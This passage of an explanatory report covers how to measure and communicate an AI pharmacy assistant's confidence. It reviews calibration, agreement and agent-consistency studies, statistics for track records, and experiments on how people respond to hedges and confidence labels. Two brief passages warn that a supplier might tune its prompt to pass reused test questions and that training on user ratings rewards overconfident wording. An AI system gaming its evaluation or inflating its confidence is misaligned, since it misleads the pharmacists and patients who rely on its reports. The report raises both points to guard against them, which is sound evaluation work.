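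Rewording doesn't fix 62% of errors, though. On a typical question of this kind, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer, so a majority vote would still have been wrong. The supplier can treat disagreement between the answers as a warning, but someone still has to look up the correct one.

The researchers then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of errors that the model never got right and never expressed doubt about fell from 36% to 4%, because it now admitted uncertainty at least once about most of them. The study's seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed half of the remaining 4%.

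Researchers use "confabulations" for two kinds of error. Kim and colleagues mean confident errors that persist through every rewording, while Farquhar and colleagues mean errors that change from run to run, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. A supplier that promises to detect confabulations could mean either, so it helps buyers to ask which.

Test questions should also look like the ones people type, because testing only on tidy questions can overstate an assistant's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite agents' tasks with typos, abbreviations and missing words, keeping the meaning the same. Most leading models handled the rewritten customer service tasks well, but several lost considerable accuracy on open-ended research tasks. The models handled simulated tool failures better than the sloppy phrasing.

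### Agreement compared with verbal confidence

In the best-known early comparison, agreement across repeated runs was a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence. OpenAI's Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the SimpleQA questions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) and asked models each question 100 times. The models consistently overstated their confidence, but the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer that appeared in 60 of 100 runs was right about 60% of the time. All the models tested are long out of date.

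Recent results are mixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared verbal confidence with agreement across repeated samples, using 100 trivia questions and two model families. Verbal confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement with three extra samples had only 0.77 and 0.79. All three extra samples agreed with four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight. With so few errors, the AUROCs are imprecise, and three extra samples allow only four possible agreement scores. Still, the gap is large, and verbal confidence takes almost no extra computation.

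Ding found the opposite order on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for verbal confidence, but the margins of error were far wider than the difference. Verbal confidence was usable on only 39 of the questions. On a set of 50 competition mathematics problems, the program could read a confidence statement for only three.

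The two signals may work better together. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that combining them on mathematics problems gave an average AUROC of 0.88, higher than either alone. On trivia, however, Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a fixed mix of the two.

This evidence doesn't justify a general ranking, because the better score depends on the model, the questions and the number of samples. Agreement also had the advantage with the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. A supplier can find out which score works better for its own assistant by computing both for the hospital's 200 scored answers. Agreement multiplies the running cost, so it is worth using on every question only if it clearly beats the verbal score.

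### Five runs of the same task

Agents need a different kind of repeat test, because two runs can take different steps and still both succeed. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. For each task *t*, they took the share of successful runs, *p*, and averaged a consistency score over all *T* tasks:

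$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

| Successful runs out of five | *p* | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Two agents that each succeed in 80% of runs can have different consistency scores. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1, so the consistency score means little without the success rate.

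Using only five runs per task also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will sometimes pass or fail all five by luck, and its expected score is 0.20 instead of the 0 it would get with unlimited runs.

All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers had set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Some variation remained from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. A product that uses a higher temperature could be even less consistent. An earlier preprint had an error in the consistency calculation, so readers should use the figures from the version published at the ICML conference in 2026.

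The researchers also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. On GAIA's open-ended tasks, the models got better at stating how often they succeed overall, but not at telling which attempts had failed.

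### When the answer key is wrong

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues (2025), whom Rabanser and colleagues cite, found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. With those tasks removed, the agents' accuracy and calibration rose markedly, though consistency did not reliably improve.

Grading errors can also distort a hospital's figures. If the pharmacists score answers against an outdated drug reference and mark six correct "95% sure" answers as wrong, measured accuracy for that group falls from 90% (135 of 150) to 86% (129 of 150). The assistant would then seem overconfident by nine percentage points instead of five. It is more dangerous to mark a harmful answer as right, which the graders will do if the assistant learned the same outdated rule that the reference contains.

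Even a carefully checked answer key contains mistakes. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and answer, a second answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. The team estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the benchmark's questions or answers were still faulty.

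### Building a track record

A track record should be based on the questions pharmacists actually ask. The simplest way to get one is to draw 200 at random from all the questions pharmacists asked in, say, the past three months. Cases that staff reported as mistakes make a poor sample because they contain too many errors. Answers that pharmacists chose to check are also unrepresentative, since people tend to check what already looks doubtful.

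Before scoring starts, the department has to define a right answer. It might require the recommendation to match the current drug reference and count a missing warning about a severe interaction as an error. It also needs a rule for questions the assistant declines to answer. In the SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 38% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%. But Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1%, so of the questions each attempted, Claude got 45% right and GPT-4o 38%. If the department reports only one of these figures, its choice can make an assistant that often declines look better or worse than one that rarely does.

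The graders should not see the assistant's confidence. Someone who has just read "95% sure" may check less carefully for mistakes, which would make the confidence scores appear more accurate than they are. The department can remove the number and any hedging words before handing over the text. Better still, the grader can answer the question first, as the second person did for SimpleQA, and then compare the two answers.

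Wei and colleagues discarded questions on which their two annotators disagreed. That suits a benchmark, but a hospital that did the same would remove many of its hardest cases and overstate the assistant's accuracy. If two pharmacists disagree on a case, a third should settle it instead.

A language model can do some of the marking. OpenAI's automatic grader disagreed with human readers on two of 300 answers. But it marked 56 of the third person's answers wrong, and 15 of those verdicts were mistakes. Drug advice is harder to mark than these short factual answers, which had an answer key, so a pharmacist should at least read every answer the model marks wrong and a random sample of those it marks right.

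### How much 200 cases can tell

The 200 scored answers are a sample, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the hospital repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the assistant's true accuracy. Wilson's formula works well for shares like these, with *n* as the number of answers, *p* as the share right and *z* = 1.96:

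$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 170 right answers out of 200, this is (0.8596 ± 0.0504) ÷ 1.0192, or 79% to 89%.

| Answers | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All: 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| "95% sure": 135 of 150 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| "75% sure": 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |

The interval for "95% sure" ends just below 95%, so there is some evidence that the assistant is overconfident when it uses that label. The interval for "75% sure" includes 75%, so that label could be accurate. The two intervals don't overlap, so it is fairly safe to conclude that answers with the higher label are correct more often. The hospital would need about four times as many cases to halve the width of an interval.

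A perfect record needs its own calculation. If the assistant makes errors at a rate *e*, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent cases is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$e=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.0295$$

An assistant that is wrong 3% of the time would still get through 100 cases without an error about once in 20 attempts. When a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To show that fatal mistakes occur less than once in 1,000 answers, a hospital would therefore need around 3,000 cases with no fatal mistakes.

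These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Running 20 questions ten times each does not produce 200 independent cases, and 40 questions about the same two drugs provide much less information than 40 questions about different drugs. Ding accounted for this by resampling whole participants and whole questions when computing margins of error, instead of treating every row of data as independent.

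### Which past cases count as similar

A record of answers mostly about aspirin and warfarin is little help to a pharmacist asking about a newly approved drug. A past case is similar to a new question if the same things are likely to make the assistant right or wrong on both. For drug questions, those probably include the type of question, the class of drug, how much has been published about it, and complications such as kidney disease or pregnancy. It also matters whether the assistant could see the patient's chart. The department should use only features it can identify before anyone knows whether the answer is right, because those are all it will have for a new question.

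Narrower groups fit the new question better but contain fewer cases. Suppose that ten of the 200 questions concerned newly approved drugs and the assistant got eight right. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 49% to 94%, so the assistant could be excellent on these questions or right only about half the time.

The department can also mistake chance variation for a real pattern. If it splits the 200 answers into 20 groups of ten and the assistant is 85% accurate on all of them, each group has about a 5% chance of showing six or fewer right answers, so one of the 20 will probably look bad by luck alone. The department can reduce this risk by choosing the groups before scoring and by collecting fresh cases for any group that looks bad before acting on the result.

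Rare types of question have to come from a deliberate search, since a random sample will contain hardly any. Say the hospital gathers 90 more questions about newly approved drugs, and in total 70 of those 100 answers are right. It now has a usable figure for that group, but it can't simply add the cases to the rest. Pooling them with the other 190 answers, of which 162 were right, gives 232 of 290, or 80%. New drugs make up only 5% of the questions pharmacists ask, so the overall accuracy is

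$$0.95\times\frac{162}{190}+0.05\times\frac{70}{100}\approx 0.845$$

or about 84.5%.

### After a model update

A track record applies only to the version of the system that produced the answers. Providers update their models often, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that can't be seen from its accuracy. Even a small edit to the prompt can change an agent's behaviour. The hospital should therefore store the model version, the prompt and the date with every answer, which would have avoided the main weakness of Ding's study. If the provider lets customers stay on a fixed version, the hospital can delay updating until it has tested the new one.

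The supplier can put the same 200 questions to the new version, and pharmacists need to score only the answers where the advice has changed, provided the drug reference hasn't changed too. If the new version corrects 12 of the 30 errors but gets six of the 170 right answers wrong, its accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, or 176 out of 200. This is weak evidence of improvement because only 18 answers changed between right and wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to six would still happen about 24% of the time.

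The six new errors deserve attention whatever the total, because pharmacists may have learned to trust the assistant on those questions. The confidence scores also need to be checked again, as they do after a change of prompt, even if overall accuracy hasn't changed.

If the hospital reuses the same 200 questions, a supplier that adjusts its prompt to get them right will improve its score on those questions more than on new ones. The hospital can guard against this by withholding some scored questions from the supplier and adding recent ones before each test. The recent questions also cover drugs that did not exist when the record began.

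## How people respond to confident and hedged answers

The hospital can learn from the 200 scored answers how often "95% sure" is right, but not how pharmacists respond to that label. They might believe it, ignore it, or rely on something else, such as how thorough the explanation looks. Most experiments on this question used members of the public and models that are now out of date. The results are still useful because the experiments tested how readers respond, although people's expectations of AI may have changed since.

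### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

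Participants saw no confidence score. The researchers measured the model's own confidence by the token probability of the chosen option or, for trivia, by a true-or-false score. They picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well each kind of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

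| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about which answers were wrong, and very little of it reached the reader. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. There was also a calibration gap: readers' confidence was further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' confidence was, mostly because readers thought the answers were better than they were. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their expected calibration error was 0.29, the same as everyone else's. (Rating oneself as knowledgeable is not the same as being a pharmacist, so this doesn't show that real expertise is useless.)

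A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording of the models' answers ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. Long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones inspired more than a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

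Readers were no better at spotting errors with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the bare sentence (AUROC 0.57). If the pharmacy assistant writes a paragraph about liver enzymes for one drug and a single line for another, pharmacists may trust the first answer more for no good reason.

The researchers then reanalysed their existing data to see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Each participant had seen a mixture of styles, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the style happened to fit, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models. This is encouraging, but people who used a consistently worded assistant for months might respond differently from people who saw the styles shuffled.

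Participants judged the AI's answers more accurately, but their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The model's overall accuracy was around 50%, so participants were overruling it on questions where it was weaker than usual, but they had no better answer to give. Keeping only the ratings with matched wording did not change this. A pharmacist with a drug reference is in a much better position to correct the AI, provided its wording prompts them to check the reference.

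### How much a phrase changes reliance

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a simulated trivia task by varying the phrase that introduced each answer.

| Opening phrase | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
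| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Differences of a few points mean little here. "I am sure it's" got 84% and "I'm sure it's" got 88%, and all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "most likely" is harder to dismiss. Liu and Cohan found that a model's choice of hedge often carries little information about its internal confidence, yet readers may take one hedge to mean an even chance of being right and another to mean the answer is very likely right.

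The effect of a phrase also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first studied how models hedge by giving GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with examples that prompted them to say how sure they were. Native-level speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers.

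GPT-4o largely followed the habits of each language in how confidently it worded its answers. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, comparable to "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of the English answers it worded strongly, 15% of the German and Japanese ones, 16% of the French ones and 18% of the Mandarin ones. For the smaller Llama model, the error rate for strongly worded answers ranged from 38% in English to 77% in German. One weakness of the study is that GPT-4o included a usable phrase in only 29% of its English answers, against 77% in Japanese, and the researchers left out answers without one.

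They then tested 45 bilingual readers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they read only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up later. People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on weak phrases in Japanese than in English, apparently because readers discount hedging where it is ordinary politeness.

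Rathi and colleagues calculate an "overreliance risk" by multiplying the rate at which people rely on strong phrases by the error rate of strongly worded answers. For GPT-4o this is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%, in English and about 12% in Japanese. They calculated these rates rather than observing them, and assumed that people would rely equally on right and wrong answers. The calculation also covers only strongly worded answers, so it doesn't account for how much less often GPT-4o uses strong wording in Japanese. The finding about readers is more solid, and a hospital whose staff work in several languages shouldn't assume that a hedge tested in English will work after translation.

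People tended to rely on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", even more than on replies that declared certainty. An assistant that doesn't mention its confidence therefore still encourages people to rely on its answers.

### Hedges placed at random

A hedge that lowers reliance can be good or bad, depending on whether the answer is wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment that separated the two cases. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they wanted. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were right.

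For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The software chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was just as likely to be correct as an unhedged one.

| Group | People | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
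| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges shifted both measures in the same direction, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance. People without the AI did best, which is less surprising given that the AI was no more accurate than a coin flip.

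Kim and colleagues conclude that the first-person form has the stronger effect. The evidence for that is thin. Only the first-person group differed reliably from the group without hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ reliably from each other in agreement or accuracy. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers inside each group even points the other way:

| Share of people who answered correctly | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
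|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Here the impersonal hedge had larger effects, both helpful and harmful. It moved 15 people in 100 away from a wrong answer and 12 in 100 away from a right one.

The first-person hedge may have worked partly by making people wary of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 43.6% of the people in the first-person group answered correctly, compared with 33.0% of those who never saw a hedge. This breakdown by whether the AI was right was exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale).

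It is odd at first sight that a random hedge should improve anyone's accuracy. It did so because the AI was wrong half the time, and people who doubted it could search for the answer. If the AI is right with probability *p*, a hedge improves accuracy on average only when

$$(1-p)\times\text{gain when wrong} > p\times\text{loss when right}$$

The first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. Used at random, it therefore improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right less than 8.4 ÷ 11.4, or 74%, of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the limit is 15.2 ÷ 26.9, or 57%. The pharmacy assistant is right 85% of the time, so if pharmacists reacted as these people did, random first-person hedges would lower their accuracy by about one point and impersonal ones by nearly eight.

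Accuracy is a crude measure here, because accepting a wrong answer about a drug is worse than rejecting a right one and looking it up. Still, the calculation shows that hedging helped in this experiment because the AI was often wrong, so a supplier can't take the result as evidence that hedging every answer is safe.

### Whether hedges make people check

A pharmacist who doubts an AI's answer can check it or reject it, and only checking makes good use of the hedge. Kim and colleagues asked people what they had based each of their own answers on. With first-person hedges, 34% reported using their own internet search when the AI's answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not. With impersonal hedges, the difference was smaller (27% compared with 19%) and could be due to chance. People did, however, spend longer on questions where the AI hedged impersonally (2.2 minutes compared with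 1.8).

Hedges restored only a small part of the checking that AI answers had displaced. Of the people with no AI, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

Outside the laboratory the effect seems weaker still. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. In each one, an assistant's answer was followed by the user's next message. A language model sorted the messages into three kinds, after removing those that didn't respond to a checkable claim:

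- *checking*, such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- *challenging*, such as telling the assistant that the date is wrong
- *accepting*, which includes carrying on without comment

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the 368,644 answers that remained. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation, Biswas and Lin found that when an answer contained a hedge, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. These differences are small. If all 28.7% had been checks, raising the ratio by a tenth would bring the share to about 31%.

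The pattern was clearer in conversations that opened with a request for technical help, where hedges were associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and noticeably less challenging (0.86). Someone fixing a computer can often use a hedge to decide what to ask next. Drug questions may be similar, but the study has no separate figures for them.

These associations may not be causal, because a hard question could lead to both the hedge and the follow-up. The records also leave out checks made outside the conversation, which matter most to a hospital. A user who looked up the answer in a drug reference and then carried on would count as accepting it, while a user who asked "Are you sure?" would count as checking, despite only asking the same system again. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured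 how many checks the model missed.

Users may also have had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers invoked research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Much of the checking came from particular conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Whether users question an answer seems to depend more on who is asking, and about what, than on whether the answer hedges.

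People may rely on a confidence display instead of checking the AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment that tested three such displays with 192 people and hard medical questions. Scores attached to each step of the AI's reasoning reduced outside checking, and none of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

### Labels that match the answer

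*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence labels that were either exactly right or exactly misleading, unlike random hedges, which carry no information. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles with five options each. They first answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's advice and a statement that it was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer.

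The AI was a script. It gave the right answer to ten puzzles and a wrong answer to the other ten, which was still much better than people's unaided accuracy of about 26% in a pilot. The researchers also scripted the labels:

| Type of puzzle | What the script did | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated" | High confidence on right advice, low on wrong advice | 8 |
| "Miscalibrated" | High confidence on wrong advice, low on right advice | 7 |
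| Intermediate | Medium confidence | 5 |

After the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

The contrast is striking, but this study uses "calibrated" in an unusual way. The term usually describes a whole set of answers, which can be well calibrated and still include confident errors. Fregosi and colleagues apply it to single answers. A person who followed every high-confidence label and ignored every low-confidence one would accept all the right advice and reject all the wrong advice on the eight calibrated puzzles, and do the reverse on the seven miscalibrated ones. Following the labels was therefore bound to help in the first group and hurt in the second.

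By this standard, the pharmacy assistant's confidence would be miscalibrated on 50 of the 200 answers: the 15 wrong ones marked "95% sure" and the 35 right ones marked "75% sure". Yet both labels are within five points of the actual share of right answers. An assistant would need an AUROC of 1 to be calibrated on every answer in Fregosi's sense. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what a perfect error detector could achieve than to what a hospital would get by correcting the assistant's confidence figures.

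The experiment does provide good evidence that people follow the label. Fregosi and colleagues computed an index for people who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice. An index above 1 means that they rejected the advice more often than they accepted it. The index was 0.53 when the label was high and 5.96 when it was low, so a low label led these people to reject most of the correct advice they received.

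A second index measures how often people who started with the right answer abandoned it after receiving wrong advice. It was 0.14 when the advice was labelled low-confidence and 0.46 when it was labelled high-confidence. Confident wrong advice misled more people, but most still kept their own answer. The index excludes people who started with a wrong answer, who were the majority because the puzzles were hard.

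Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence didn't fit its advice, but simply following the confidence label would produce the same pattern of results. The second index is 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice because both figures cover the same cases, in which wrong advice had a high-confidence label.

People also rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Matching the confidence label to the truth raised the rating only from 2.09 to 2.21. A supplier that tunes its assistant on user ratings would therefore have a reason to make it sound more confident.

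All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so advice may also have been easier to use on the calibrated puzzles. The first three puzzles had correct advice and no misleading labels, which could have taught people to trust the labels.

### What a well-placed hedge is worth

Real hedges are a better guide than chance to whether an answer is right, but an imperfect one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares the same hedge placed in two ways, which comes closest to the choice a supplier faces. In its task, a person describes a pattern and an AI (GPT-4.1) picks the pieces to build it, but the person can't see which piece the AI has picked. In the study, 210 adults in the United Kingdom viewed recorded exchanges, took the person's role and chose whether to carry on, undo the move, ask the AI to explain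 or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages.

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and a hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

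With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for, which gave them evidence about the answer itself. It did not lead them to accept fewer right moves.

In the third version, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct piece to hedge only wrong moves. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 points and acceptance of right moves by five. No product can do this, since a system able to identify its wrong answers could correct them.

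A supplier could build the fourth version. GPT-4.1 had separately stated a probability for each available piece, and the software added a hedge when those probabilities were widely spread. Over all the recorded moves, the stated probability of the chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.65, the same as the pharmacy assistant's. On the moves in this experiment, it was 0.50, no better than chance. Acceptance of right moves fell by 19 points, and acceptance of wrong moves fell by only seven. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because each group had only about 42 people and the experiment recorded intentions instead of live decisions.

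Suppose, purely as an illustration, that pharmacists responded to the 200 drug answers at these rates, although the puzzle AI was wrong far more often. Compared with a description alone, well-placed hedges would lead them to accept about six fewer of the 30 errors but reject about eight more right answers. With badly placed hedges, they would accept two fewer errors and reject 31 more right answers. The words on the screen would be identical in both cases, so pharmacists could not tell a useful hedge from a useless one.

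The assistant's real labels are somewhere in between. If it hedged its 50 "75% sure" answers and the pharmacists looked up every one, they would find 15 errors. If they looked up 50 answers at random, they would find seven or eight, so the hedge would help them find about twice as many errors with the same number of lookups. If they rejected the hedged answers without looking them up, they would also lose the 35 correct ones. Neither habit would catch the errors marked "95% sure", which confident wording makes pharmacists more likely to accept.

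## How people respond to a track record

Pharmacists who use the assistant every day could learn from its mistakes and stop taking "95% sure" at face value. Whether they do depends largely on *outcome feedback*, which means finding out after a decision whether the AI's answer was right. Psychologists studied its effects with human advisers before anyone studied them with AI.

### Confident witnesses and advisers

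People usually find a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. But Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. After an error, the less confident witness could seem more credible. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. The choices depended on whether a witness had been confident when right and unsure when wrong, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

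In those experiments, people could easily see that a witness had made a mistake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how hard this was to find out. Their participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was right on all five photographs or wrong on all five, and stated a confidence of about 95% or about 30%. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

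$$\text{persuasiveness}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds, which gives a score of 0.75. The table shows average scores for 377 people.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
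|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers more, and the advisers' confidence made no reliable difference. Without feedback, people could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and followed the confident ones. Relying on confidence is reasonable when there is no other evidence, but it gives an adviser who is always wrong as much influence as an equally confident one who is always right.

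When people had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, they did so only 22% of the time. They did so less often with confident advisers (an average of 0.6 times out of five) than with unconfident ones (1.6 times). Nobody could earn more than two tickets per photograph, so declining may often have been sensible. Pharmacists face a similar trade-off, because looking up a drug takes minutes. If they look up only the "75% sure" answers, they won't learn how often the "95% sure" ones are wrong.

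People did not ignore a bad adviser even when feedback was free. In an earlier experiment with 184 people, advisers who had been wrong five times in a row still had a persuasiveness of 0.54 on the next five photographs. Participants had some reason to keep listening because they believed the adviser had seen a better picture.

### Accuracy figures that users are told

A hospital that has scored a sample of answers can tell pharmacists the result, so that they don't have to discover the track record themselves. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested the effect of such a figure on 1,994 people, who predicted whether speed daters wanted to see each other again. Each time, participants were shown a model's prediction and could switch to it. The instructions gave the model's accuracy on earlier cases as 60%, 70%,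 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. All participants saw the same model predictions.

People who read a higher stated accuracy switched to the model's prediction more often. Halfway through, they saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% on the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy still affected them after that, but less. In a second experiment, it still had an effect when the model had got all 20 cases right, but almost none when the observed accuracy was 55%.

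However, 20 cases are weak evidence of a model's accuracy. A score of 16 out of 20 gives a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 92%, so the model's true accuracy could have been almost any of the figures that people had read. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) warn in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that people may rely too heavily on what they see in such a short trial.

Rechkemmer and Yin used the same dating task but also showed a confidence score with each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy both affected how often people followed the model. Higher confidence made people think the model's predictions were more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether people followed them. This seems to conflict with Fregosi and colleagues' finding that people follow confidence labels, but the designs differ. Rechkemmer and Yin showed some people a generally confident model and others a generally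 unconfident one, while Fregosi and colleagues varied the label from answer to answer, as the pharmacy assistant does.

Stating an AI's accuracy can also make people rely on it more when they should not. In Lai and Tan's (2019) *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. On their own they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. Seeing the model's prediction raised people's accuracy to 62%, and also seeing the 87% figure raised it to 75%.

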